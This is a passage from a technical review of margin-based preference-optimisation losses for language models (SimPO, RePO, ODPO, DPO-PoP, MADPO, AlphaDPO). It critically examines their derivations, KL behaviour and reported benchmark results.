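The last row, DPO with length normalisation, is SimPO with γ replaced by beta times the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities for the two responses. This varying offset does almost as well as the constant on Mistral-Base, but far worse than no offset on Mistral-Instruct (21.7 against 30.9). How much a constant helps therefore depends on what the reference model would have contributed, although differences in beta may account for some of the gap.

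### What happens as the margin grows

Meng and colleagues also trained Mistral-Base with different values of γ. As γ increased, the model ranked more of the held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Larger margins spread out the distribution of reward gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses, which eventually degraded the model.

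The rise in ranking accuracy fits the theory of Mohri and Zhong, whose bound on ranking errors favours large margins. But the win rate falls, which shows that a model can become better at ranking two given responses while becoming worse at writing its own. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between separating the pairs and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated, and leave the question to later work.

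Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, apply a constant margin to a different score, which measures how evenly a response spreads its information over its tokens. They too found that a larger margin lowers log-probabilities. The evidence for a best margin is weaker. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 58.6% and 63.2% as they raised γ/beta from 0.1 to 1.3. It peaked at 0.3, but they estimate an error of about ±2.5 points for such scores, so the peak may not be real. On Mistral 7B, the smallest margin gave the highest win rate, 34.3%, and most of the larger ones did clearly worse.

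The best margin γ may depend on the data. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with SimPO on two kinds of pairs. On low-gap pairs, whose responses are similar in quality, the win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On high-gap pairs, the win rate barely changed, from 31.5% to 30.2%. They conclude that γ should match the gaps in the data.

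However, the low-gap runs used a beta of 2 and the high-gap runs a beta of 10. The required difference in log-probability per token, γ/beta, was therefore 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the low-gap runs, but only 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the high-gap runs. For the run that collapsed, this meant a 20-fold difference in typical token probability. The experiment shows that a margin this large ruins training, but it does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of beta.

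The argument about shared tokens is more convincing. If two responses differ in only a tenth of their tokens, and the model gives the shared tokens nearly equal probabilities in both, an average log-probability difference of 0.5 per token requires an average difference of about 5 at the tokens that differ, or a factor of about 150 in probability. A constant margin per token is much harder to meet for near-duplicates than for responses that differ throughout.

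### Does KL stay small without a KL term?

Neither SimPO's score nor its margin uses the starting model, but Meng and colleagues report that SimPO's KL divergence from that model is "reasonably small". They give three reasons: the learning rate is small, the preference data cover many subjects and tasks, and large language models can learn from new data without forgetting much of what they knew. All three are conditions of training rather than properties of the loss.

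Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence from the reference model for SimPO and DPO at several values of beta. Raising beta lowered KL for both methods, and more sharply for DPO. SimPO has no KL penalty, so a stronger penalty cannot explain its decrease. A plausible cause is that raising beta with γ fixed reduces γ/beta, so the gradient weight fades at a smaller difference in average log-probability between the two responses. On Mistral-Base, a smaller beta gave higher win rates despite the higher KL, and Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

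They measured KL only on preferred responses from a held-out set. This leaves out the rejected responses, where Zeng and colleagues saw DPO drift fastest, and the trained model's own outputs, which the reverse KL in DPO's objective averages over. KL can be low on the preferred responses even if the model has drifted far on other text.

One of Meng and colleagues' models shows evidence of such movement. After users complained that the released Llama 3 checkpoints had become worse at other tasks, the team retrained the model at three learning rates and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

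| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9 points and lowered the mathematics score by about 20. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, however, scores on all three tests hardly changed between learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. So a small learning rate limits the damage, but how small it must be depends on the model.

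Including a reference model in the loss, as DPO does, doesn't prevent this damage either. In an earlier evaluation with a different GSM8K procedure, the same Llama 3 model's score fell from 68.7% to 50.7% with SimPO and to 49.8% with DPO. An extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response did help. Adding it to SimPO v0.2 raised the GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

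Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that without explicit regularisation SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, in which the model reaches a low loss while its output degenerates.

### Entropy in place of the KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, looked for that failure. They begin by deriving SimPO's reference-free score from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

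average reward + α × entropy of the policy.

The best policy is proportional to exp( r(x, y)/α ). Solving for the reward and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model, as in DPO, gives a preference probability of

σ( α × log π(y⁺|x) − α × log π(y⁻|x) ).

This is DPO's result with a reference that gives every response the same probability. The derivation yields neither length normalisation nor the margin, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as later, practical additions.

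The reverse KL penalty rewards entropy and penalises the policy for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model. The maximum-entropy objective keeps only the entropy reward. To test whether that is enough, Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The training was online, so the model wrote new summaries and a separate reward model scored them.

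Training was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with the KL penalty, but runs with the entropy bonus over-optimised at that rate, so the learned reward kept improving while the summaries got worse. The smallest model trained well with the bonus at 10⁻⁷, but did equally well without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, while the largest was stable at 10⁻⁷.

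Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to what happens once the policy drifts from the reference. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus also grows, but it rewards text more when the policy assigns it a low probability, regardless of the reference. When they reversed the sign of the bonus, the 1-billion-parameter model became stable at 10⁻⁶ but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd ordering of model sizes may be due to chance.

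None of this tests SimPO itself, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and never has its new outputs scored. In a smaller experiment in the appendix, Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1-billion-parameter model with the SimPO loss on the summarisation pairs. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works for DPO, SimPO over-optimised at every margin they tried, including zero. Log-probabilities fell extremely low, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO trained well at a lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

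That result supports the first reason Meng and colleagues give, the small learning rate, and suggests that the other two are not sufficient alone. It also counts against Çağatan and Akgün's proposal that a fixed margin partly replaces the reference model's stabilising role. They observe that the reference log ratio, averaged over each batch, stays within a narrow range during DPO training, much like a constant. But a batch average doesn't show how much the ratio varies between pairs, and in their own runs a larger constant made training less stable.

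### RePO and a hard cut-off

If the trouble comes from widening gaps that are already wide, one remedy is to stop at the margin. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, replace SimPO's logistic function with a ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Their ReLU-based preference optimization is unrelated to the regret-based RePO of Kim and colleagues, and here the name means the ReLU method. Its loss is

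max( 0, c − (a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)) ),

where c is a required difference per token, like γ/beta in SimPO. Beta disappears, and c is the only setting left to tune. Wu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default and used 0.4 or 0.6 in their main experiments. Unlike SLiC-HF, the earlier hinge loss, RePO averages over tokens and has no extra term to keep up the probability of a target text.

RePO is the limit of SimPO as beta grows with γ/beta held fixed, because the logistic loss then approaches a hinge. With γ/beta = 0.3 and beta = 2, SimPO's gradient weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the difference in average log-probability rises from −0.7 to 1.3. With beta = 10, the weight falls by the same amount as the difference rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

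Wu and colleagues tested the connection by raising SimPO's beta from 1 to 10 with c fixed. SimPO's performance improved, then levelled off close to RePO's. In their main comparison, RePO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 57.7% on Llama 3 v0.2, against 55.6% for SimPO, and 73.6% against 72.4% on Gemma 2. On Mistral the two were within 0.2 points. These gains are small, but RePO has one fewer hyperparameter to tune.

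With c = 0.4 on a run of 467 steps, 48% of pairs were already past the margin at step 200 and 58% at step 400. The cut-off stopped those pairs from affecting training, and this did not make the model worse. Wu and colleagues also applied the cut-off to DPO's implicit rewards, which raised the win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. The hinge may therefore have done poorly in Qu and colleagues' tests more because of its settings than its shape.

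A loss that stops widening a pair's gap at the margin differs from one that also pulls wider gaps back to it. The ξ-DPO method of Fan and colleagues divides the difference in average log-probability by the combined size of the two averages, which cancels beta and keeps the result between −1 and 1. It then penalises the squared distance from a target, with almost no penalty for pairs beyond that target. On Llama 3 v0.2, this version reached a win rate of 57.5%, and a version with no penalty beyond the target reached 57.2%. With the full squared penalty, which also narrows gaps wider than the target, the win rate was 21.7%, below the 24.0% of the model before training. IPO, which also pulls gaps back, scored 40.6% in the same work, so the pull alone probably doesn't explain so large a drop.

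The choice of c still matters. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the average difference between the training pairs kept growing while the win rate rose and then fell, as in the SimPO sweep. They propose this average as a substitute for KL that takes less compute because it needs no reference model. They also show that the kind of curve researchers use to relate reward to KL fits their win rates.

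The average may well be a useful warning sign within one family of runs, but it does not measure drift. As with IPO, both responses in a pair can lose probability together without changing the difference between them. The ReLU does not limit this, since it does not pull the model back toward its starting point.

### Lowering the margin during training

Wu and colleagues changed RePO's margin c steadily over a single pass through the data instead of keeping it constant. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.2 gave better results than a fixed value, but lowering it only to 0.8, or raising it from 0 to 0.2, gave worse results.

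Their explanation is that the model underfits early on and benefits from strong updates, while a smaller margin later reduces overfitting. For example, a pair with a difference of 0.5 starts well below the margin and has full weight. If its difference stays at 0.5, the margin falls below it 62.5% of the way through training, and the pair drops out. By the end, only pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely ranks correctly still contribute. The schedule therefore stops pushing well-separated pairs further apart late in training, when the model has already moved furthest.

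The two unsuccessful schedules are less informative about timing because their average margins are 0.9 and 0.1, and a fixed margin near either extreme also does poorly. The successful schedule averages 0.6, the fixed value that Wu and colleagues chose for Llama 3. Only a comparison with a schedule that rises from 0.2 to 1.0, which has the same average, isolates the benefit of lowering the margin rather than raising it.

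## Margins set by how much better one response is

Several methods replace the constant margin with one that grows with the strength of the preference. The idea comes from reward model training, which uses the same logistic loss, so −log σ(d − m) still applies, where d is now the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses.

### Reward models in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes an early version. Annotators picked the better of two responses and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta's researchers converted each rating into a margin and tested two margin scales on their helpfulness reward model. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly.

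| Margins, strongest rating first | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins improve accuracy most on the clearest pairs, but the larger margins slightly reduce it on the closest ones. Either scale raises average accuracy by about half a point. If the test set held 1,000 pairs from each of Meta's 14 batches, that is little more than the sampling error of a single average.

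The margin also pushed the reward model's scores toward two extremes, especially with the larger margin scale. Meta's researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift. In the KL-regularised objective, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving beta, so stretched scores let the policy drift further from the reference model unless developers rescale them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) confirms that Meta removed the margin from its next reward model, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but giving no figures. Meta kept collecting strength ratings but used them to filter the data, training both the reward model and DPO only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Those two ratings have margins of 1 and 2/3 on the smaller Llama 2 scale, so the margin would have been nearly constant after filtering.

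Filtering may therefore be part of the reason the margin stopped helping. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins based on estimated preference strength brought only minor gains on strong preferences alone, where the differences were already large, but a clear gain across all the data. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most developers still reduce ratings to a binary label, and no standard way of using preference strength has emerged.

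### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues brought the idea into DPO. Their offset is

m = α × f( score(y⁺) − score(y⁻) ),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the offset's strength. The scores can come from a classifier, a reward model or human ratings. Setting α to zero gives DPO.

They justify the loss by adding random noise to the implicit rewards. The noise for each response comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, so the chance that the preferred response has the higher noisy reward is σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that it leads by more than m is σ(d − m), and ODPO maximises this probability. (The proof gives the variance of the logistic distribution as 1. The scale is 1 and the variance is about 3.3, but the result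 does not depend on it.)

This explains the form of the loss, but a preference label does not record whether one response led by more than m. Khorasani and colleagues make this point about their own margins. If two responses have equal implicit rewards and m is 1, each has a 27% chance of leading by more than 1, and there is a 46% chance that neither does. If m is −1, each chance is 73%, so the two events overlap. A loss with a nonzero margin is therefore not the likelihood of the observed labels.

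Amini and colleagues also connect ODPO to softmax-margin, which Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010. Softmax-margin adds a cost to the score of each wrong output before applying the softmax, so a model has to suppress costly mistakes further. With two responses whose implicit rewards are r⁺ and r⁻, the probability of the preferred one becomes

exp(r⁺) / ( exp(r⁺) + exp(r⁻ + cost) ) = σ(d − cost).

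This is the ODPO probability with m as the cost. A cost cannot be negative, so the two losses match only when m is at least zero. In the main ODPO experiments, m is often negative.

### The logarithm and near-ties

In those experiments α is 1 and f is the natural logarithm. Writing s for the score difference, the loss becomes

log( 1 + s × exp(−d) ),

and the gradient weight at the start of training is s/(1 + s). A difference of exactly 1 gives DPO. Below 1 the offset is negative, so the pair starts with less weight than under DPO.

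In the film-review test, a sentiment classifier scores a text as 1 − p(negative) if it labels the text negative and 1 + p(positive) if it labels it positive. If the label is whichever class has a probability above one half, negative texts score below 0.5 and positive texts above 1.5. Two texts with the same sentiment then differ by less than 0.5, so their offset is below −0.69. Two texts with opposite sentiments differ by between 1 and 2, so their offset is between 0 and 0.69.

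Amini and colleagues also tried the plain difference between the two scores and the difference between their logarithms. The table gives the offset for each choice, with the starting gradient weight in brackets.

| Scores of the two texts | Log of the difference | Plain difference | Difference of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 and 1.98 (both positive) | −4.61 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.50) | 0.01 (0.50) |
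| 0.02 and 0.01 (both negative) | −4.61 (0.01) | 0.01 (0.50) | 0.69 (0.67) |
| 1.60 and 0.40 | 0.18 (0.55) | 1.20 (0.77) | 1.39 (0.80) |
| 1.98 and 0.02 | 0.67 (0.66) | 1.96 (0.88) | 4.60 (0.99) |

When the offset uses the logarithm of the difference, near-ties have almost no effect on training, and the clearest pairs get only a third more weight than under DPO. In this task, ODPO therefore mostly reduces the gap required for weak preferences, although Amini and colleagues present it as requiring larger gaps for stronger ones.

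The plain score difference, by contrast, changes sign when the preference label is flipped, so using it as the margin is equivalent to DPO with a different reference model. When α is 1, that reference is ref × exp(score/beta), up to a normalising constant, which is the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective with the score as the reward. At this optimum, every pair still has a gradient weight of one half, so training pushes the policy further.

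### ODPO's experiments

Amini and colleagues ran the film-review test with 14 values of beta, sampling from each model with two random seeds. ODPO produced every point on the reward–KL frontier with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of the points with 7,500. They also compared the methods at a beta of 0.5, with SLiC-HF's margin set to 1.

| Training pairs | SLiC-HF: KL, reward | DPO: KL, reward | ODPO: KL, reward |
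|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.55, 0.71 | 0.39, 0.72 | 0.35, 0.76 |
| 7,500 | 3.56, 0.81 | 4.13, 0.83 | 3.09, 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 209, 0.85 | 32.3, 0.86 | 18.7, 0.89 |

ODPO's reward is 0.03 to 0.04 higher than DPO's at every size, and their 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. Its KL is also lower, but the intervals for KL do overlap. KL depends far more on the number of pairs than on the offset, since doubling the pairs multiplied it by about 80 for DPO and 50 for ODPO.

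The choice of f also mattered. With 5,000 pairs, models trained with the logarithm of the difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL of 0.4, while those trained with the plain difference needed a KL of about 1 to reach the same reward. This fits the weights in the earlier table, because the plain difference never relaxes a pair. But the size of the offsets is not the whole explanation, since the difference of logs gives clear pairs the largest offsets and its results still fell between those of the other two.

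Amini and colleagues then varied α from 0 to 1, using the logarithm, 7,500 pairs and a beta of 0.5. Higher values of α could increase both reward and divergence. The highest rewards came at α = 1, and the frontier points with low KL came from smaller values. DPO is ODPO with α = 0, so this is hard to reconcile with the comparison above, where ODPO had a lower average KL than DPO at the same beta and number of pairs. Runs at this size varied a lot, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 5.3 for DPO's KL. The offset raised reward in both experiments, but it remains unclear whether it raises or lowers KL at a fixed beta.

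In the toxicity test, Amini and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on responses to prompts that tend to draw toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half while DPO barely reduced it, and every point on the frontier came from ODPO. With 10,000 pairs, ODPO's share of the frontier fell to 57%. They don't give the scale of the toxicity scores. If the scores were probabilities, every offset was negative, and ODPO's advantage came from how it distributed weight among pairs rather than from enforcing wider gaps.

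The summarisation test used human ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. Rating differences are whole numbers from 1 to 6, which give offsets from 0 to 1.79, so ODPO can only push pairs further apart than DPO does. A one-point difference gives exactly the DPO loss. The evidence for ODPO is weaker here. Using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ODPO beat the human-written summaries more often than DPO did at all five sampling temperatures, and the difference was significant at two of them. In direct comparisons on 100 posts, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

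### Comparing preferences with each other

ODPO needs a number for the strength of each preference, and annotators who agree on the better response often disagree on that number. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking an easier question: is A's lead over B larger than C's lead over D? The two pairs may even answer different prompts. Their method, DPO-PoP, uses the reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

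−log σ( d_strong − sg( clip(d_weak) ) ).

The clip keeps the margin between 0 and 10 because training was unstable without a limit. The stop-gradient prevents training from lowering the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the margin, and this adds one extra pass through a model at each step.

All gaps are zero at the start, so training begins as DPO on the stronger preference of each comparison. The margins then grow with the policy's own gaps. AlphaDPO's margin also depends on the policy, but here human comparisons determine which gap serves as the margin for which pair.

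The loss trains only the stronger of the two preferences it compares, so how preferences are matched also changes how often each one counts. With random matching, a preference of median strength is the stronger one about half the time, and the weakest never is. Chittepu and colleagues also tested "iterative" sampling, which gives weak preferences more influence by comparing each preference with the same number of weaker ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on UltraFeedback, whose scores supplied the comparisons, and used the reward model UltraRM to judge its answers against those of a model trained with plain DPO.

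| Method | Test pairs ranked correctly (%) | Win rate against DPO (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2 | – | 11.7 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 | 12.4 |
| Loss multiplied by score difference | 72.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0 | 57.8 | 12.3 |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1 | 62.4 | 14.2 |

A margin that increases with preference strength did better than a constant margin or using the same scores to reweight the loss. Iterative sampling raised ranking accuracy by 8 points but led to worse answers than random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the model ranking more weak preferences correctly but fewer strong ones.

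A noise test that reversed up to half of the comparisons at random casts doubt on the source of that accuracy gain. Reversing half of them removes all information about which preference is stronger, yet accuracy under iterative sampling rose slightly. Win rates fell as noise increased, so the strength information seems to help the model write better answers.

Random DPO-PoP's lead over the score-difference margin is harder to assess because DPO-PoP used twice as many training examples as the other methods. Giving the score-difference method a second pass over the full dataset lowered its win rate to 56.1%, so extra training alone does not explain the lead there. But in a test with only 7,500 preferences, Chittepu and colleagues report a 17-point lead, 77% against 60%, and DPO-PoP needed at least four times as many examples to reach it. With equal numbers of examples, DPO-PoP won 57%, less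 than the score-difference method.

Another test used comparisons made by GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 preferences, a more realistic source than known scores. DPO-PoP had a 62.2% win rate against DPO, compared with 56.9% when the score difference set the margin, though their AlpacaEval intervals overlapped.

### A scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues keep the strength ratings but add a second quantity. Some prompts are vague, so raters' choices between the answers are noisier and a label carries less information. Their method, uncertainty-normalized margin DPO, therefore learns a positive scale q for each prompt. They test two places for the margin:

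- "advantage-only" uses d/q − m
- "whole-residual" uses (d − m)/q

With m = 1 and q = 2, the first expression becomes positive when the reward gap exceeds 2, and the second when it exceeds 1. The first, advantage-only form divides d by q, which is the same as dividing beta by q, so a noisy prompt can move the policy further from the reference before the loss levels off. The second, whole-residual form divides both beta and m by q, which leaves the threshold unchanged and affects only how sharply the loss bends around it.

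Most prompts in the data have a single pair, so Khorasani and colleagues cannot fit each scale separately. They split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model computes reward gaps for the group it has not seen. A small network learns to predict q, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. Training lowers q when a pair's gap exceeds its margin and raises it when the gap falls short. The network then stays fixed while the final policy trains.

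They also prove when the scale q can, in principle, be identified from the margins. Given the exact comparison scores (d − m)/q for several pairs of responses to one prompt, q is identifiable unless every margin equals the difference between fixed numbers attached to the two responses. Such margins are signed offsets equivalent to changing the reference, and changes in the rewards can absorb them completely. The margin for a single pair can always be written this way, so one pair is not enough to identify q. Khorasani and colleagues therefore do not claim that q measures raters' uncertainty, since it may also reflect errors in the auxiliary models.

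The final variant divides the log ratio for each response by the response's length. The table gives win rates against DPO for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on HelpSteer3, with another reward model as judge.

| Method | 400 prompts (%) | 800 prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Margin from strength ratings | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Advantage-only | 54.5 | 53.3 |
| Whole-residual | 59.4 | 55.8 |
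| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Length-normalised margin, q fixed at 1 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Length-normalised whole-residual | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The 800-prompt figures are more reliable, because Khorasani and colleagues used the 400 prompts to choose the best variant. The 95% intervals on the 800-prompt figures extend about 3.4 points either way. ODPO is indistinguishable from DPO, and the margin from strength ratings, which is essentially Llama 2's margin term used in DPO, is only slightly better. With a 1-billion-parameter model, both were within 1.4 points of an even split.

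Adding the learned scale to the strength margin gained only one point, but adding it to the length-normalised version gained nearly 9. On AlpacaEval, the scale raised that version's length-controlled win rate from 17.8% to 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. These results are promising, but they come from one random seed, Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the baselines, and learning the scale took five extra training runs. They support the combination more than they support strength-based margins alone.

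### MADPO and the value of close pairs

*Margin Adaptive DPO*, by Hyung Gyu Rho, seems to recommend the opposite of ODPO's logarithm. Rho argues that close pairs are the informative ones and that clear pairs encourage overfitting. His method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and takes its score difference h for each pair, counted in favour of the labelled winner. It then multiplies the DPO loss by

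w = σ(c × h) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. The weight reverts to 1 when h is below a negative cut-off, since the formula would otherwise give enormous weight to labels that the reward model strongly contradicts.

MADPO's weights change the best reward gap when labels conflict, even though the method subtracts no margin. Suppose that h is 1 and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so 73% of them favour the better response. The best gap is then 1 for DPO and c × h for MADPO. With c = 4, the maximum in one of Rho's tests, MADPO's best gap is 4, which corresponds to 98% of labels favouring the better response.

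A label that agrees with the reward model has a weight of 1.34, while one that disagrees has a weight of 0.07. The weight of an agreeing label cannot exceed 2 for any c. "Amplifying" close pairs therefore largely means ignoring the labels that contradict the reward model.

For clear pairs, the cut-off undoes most of the intended dampening. Rho's first proposition gives a best gap of c × h for every pair, but its proof covers only close ones. Beyond the cut-off, the equation in his second proof gives

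exp(D) = σ(c × h) × ( 1 + exp(h) ),

where D is the best gap. With h = 8 and c = 0.5, D is 7.98, not 4. Dampening can never lower it by more than log 2, or 0.69.

Rho trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Reddit summaries and had Gemini 3 Flash compare each pair of outputs in both orders. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35 points against DPO and 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which adjusts beta for each batch. Against the model before preference training, a version of MADPO with only the amplification scored 80 to 83 points, one with only the dampening scored 48 to 52, and DPO scored 42 to 45. Dampening contributed little, as one would expect from the algebra.

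These results do not directly contradict ODPO's. In the film-review test, the classifier's scores determine the labels, so no label is wrong and the order of a nearly tied pair hardly matters. Giving such a pair little weight does no harm. In human data, raters often disagree about close pairs, and a reward model trained on many other comparisons can correct a doubtful label. MADPO can therefore gain from close pairs even if those with uncorrected labels are of little use. The iterative version of DPO-PoP emphasised weak preferences without correcting their labels, and its answers got worse.

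Both methods were applied to Reddit summaries, where ODPO gives more weight to pairs with larger differences in ratings, while MADPO favours pairs with small differences in reward. MADPO's gain over DPO is much larger than ODPO's, but Rho used a newer model, a different judge and a learned reward in place of human ratings, and did not compare MADPO with ODPO. Running ODPO with the same reward model's scores would separate the effect of favouring close pairs from that of discounting doubtful labels, especially if the comparison included a version of DPO that drops labels that conflict with those scores.

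## Margins computed from the model's own probabilities

A margin based on preference strength needs ratings or a reward model, but each pair's margin can instead be computed from probabilities that training already produces. AlphaDPO, γ-PO and AMaPO use the policy's current probabilities, so a pair's margin changes during training. A method from 2026 uses the reference model's probabilities, which stay fixed. All four treat the margin as a constant at each training step, so unlike TDPO's offset, it changes only the gradient weight. They differ in which pairs they weight most heavily.

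### AlphaDPO's offset

Wu and colleagues, who designed AlphaDPO, object to both DPO and SimPO. In their training data the reference model's log ratio fluctuated at random, which they take as a sign that the reference struggles to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. SimPO drops the reference but gives every pair the same margin. AlphaDPO puts an "implicit reference model" into the DPO loss, proportional to

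U(y|x) × ( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )^α,

where U is a uniform distribution and α is a small positive number. Wu and colleagues describe this choice as heuristic. Beta times the new reference's log ratio for a pair is γ + α × M, where γ comes from U and

M = beta × log( π(y⁺|x) / ref(y⁺|x) ) − beta × log( π(y⁻|x) / ref(y⁻|x) ).

M is DPO's reward gap d under another name. DPO trains this quantity directly, while AlphaDPO uses it to set the margin in a SimPO-style loss:

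−log σ( u − γ − α × M* ).

Here u is SimPO's reward gap, beta times the difference in average log-probability per token. M* is M minus its mean over the training set, divided by its standard deviation, and a stop-gradient covers the whole offset. (At the very first step every M is zero, so M* is undefined and the code needs a rule for it.)

Because M* averages zero, α leaves the average margin unchanged. It lowers the margin for pairs on which the policy has moved little, or in the wrong direction, and raises it for pairs on which the policy has moved furthest toward the preferred response. Wu and colleagues argue that SimPO can increase a pair's weight when the model's reward estimate is wrong, whereas their term increases it when the estimate is right. This makes sense if many of the pairs that the policy is slow to fit have bad labels, but if those pairs are merely hard, AlphaDPO gives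 less weight to the examples from which the policy has the most left to learn.

The adjustment is modest. With the Llama 3 v0.2 settings of γ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, the margin is 0.6 for a pair one standard deviation above the mean and 0.2 for a pair one below. At u = 0.4, their gradient weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The listed values of γ (0.15, 0.4 and 0.6 on models that SimPO also used) are close to SimPO's γ/beta for those models, not to its γ. They may therefore be ratios that the code multiplies by beta, in which case the constant part of the margin is larger than the listed γ.

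### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

The γ in this offset depends on a theorem. Wu and colleagues state that replacing DPO's reference with a uniform distribution produces SimPO's loss, with γ = beta × log( U(y⁺|x) / U(y⁻|x) ) as a constant. Their proof defines U as choosing every token with probability 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so a response of |y| tokens has probability (1/V)^|y|. Substituting this gives

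beta × log V × ( |y⁻| − |y⁺| ),

which depends on length and is zero when the two responses are equally long. With Llama 3's vocabulary and a beta of 0.1, it changes by about 1.2 for every token of difference. This is the form of R-DPO's length offset, not of a constant margin.

With length normalisation, a uniform reference U gives an offset of zero, because dividing log U by the number of tokens gives −log V for every response and the two terms cancel. The result is SimPO without its margin, which agrees with the maximum-entropy derivation by Çağatan and Akgün.

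To keep γ constant and nonzero, the proof also assumes that preferred and rejected responses come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary, each with a fixed probability. This is unrealistic because two answers to the same prompt usually share many tokens. A reference that gives every winner a higher probability than its loser is also no longer uniform, because it already encodes the preference labels. The loss itself is unaffected, but the theorem provides no independent reason for SimPO's margin to be positive.

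### What alpha changes

Wu and colleagues present α as a dial between two known methods, with SimPO at 0 and DPO at 1. The SimPO end is correct. To check the other end, leave out the normalisation of M and of length, and write P for the policy's log ratio between the two responses and R for the reference's. The quantity inside σ is then

beta × P − γ − α × beta × (P − R) = (1 − α) × beta × P + α × beta × R − γ.

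At α = 1 the policy drops out of the loss's value, so the loss is the same however well the model ranks the pair. The stop-gradient still lets training push the responses apart, but with a weight of σ(γ − beta × R) that never shrinks. R has the opposite sign in DPO's expression, beta × P − beta × R, so raising α moves the loss away from DPO.

The difference appears on pairs that the reference misranks. In the earlier example of premature satisfaction (R = −3, P = −1), DPO's gradient weight was only 0.12. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0, the unnormalised AlphaDPO loss gives 0.80. Giving such pairs a large weight may be useful, but blending in some DPO would have the opposite effect.

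### The lemma about TDPO

According to the abstract, AlphaDPO provably controls the sequential KL between successive policies. The paper supports this with a lemma that M approximates TDPO's offset δ, which is beta times the difference between the rejected response's sequential KL and the preferred one's. At each position, the lemma replaces the KL's average over possible tokens with log(ref/π) for the token that appears in the response. These terms sum to log( ref(y|x) / π(y|x) ) for the whole response, and M is the difference between the two responses' sums.

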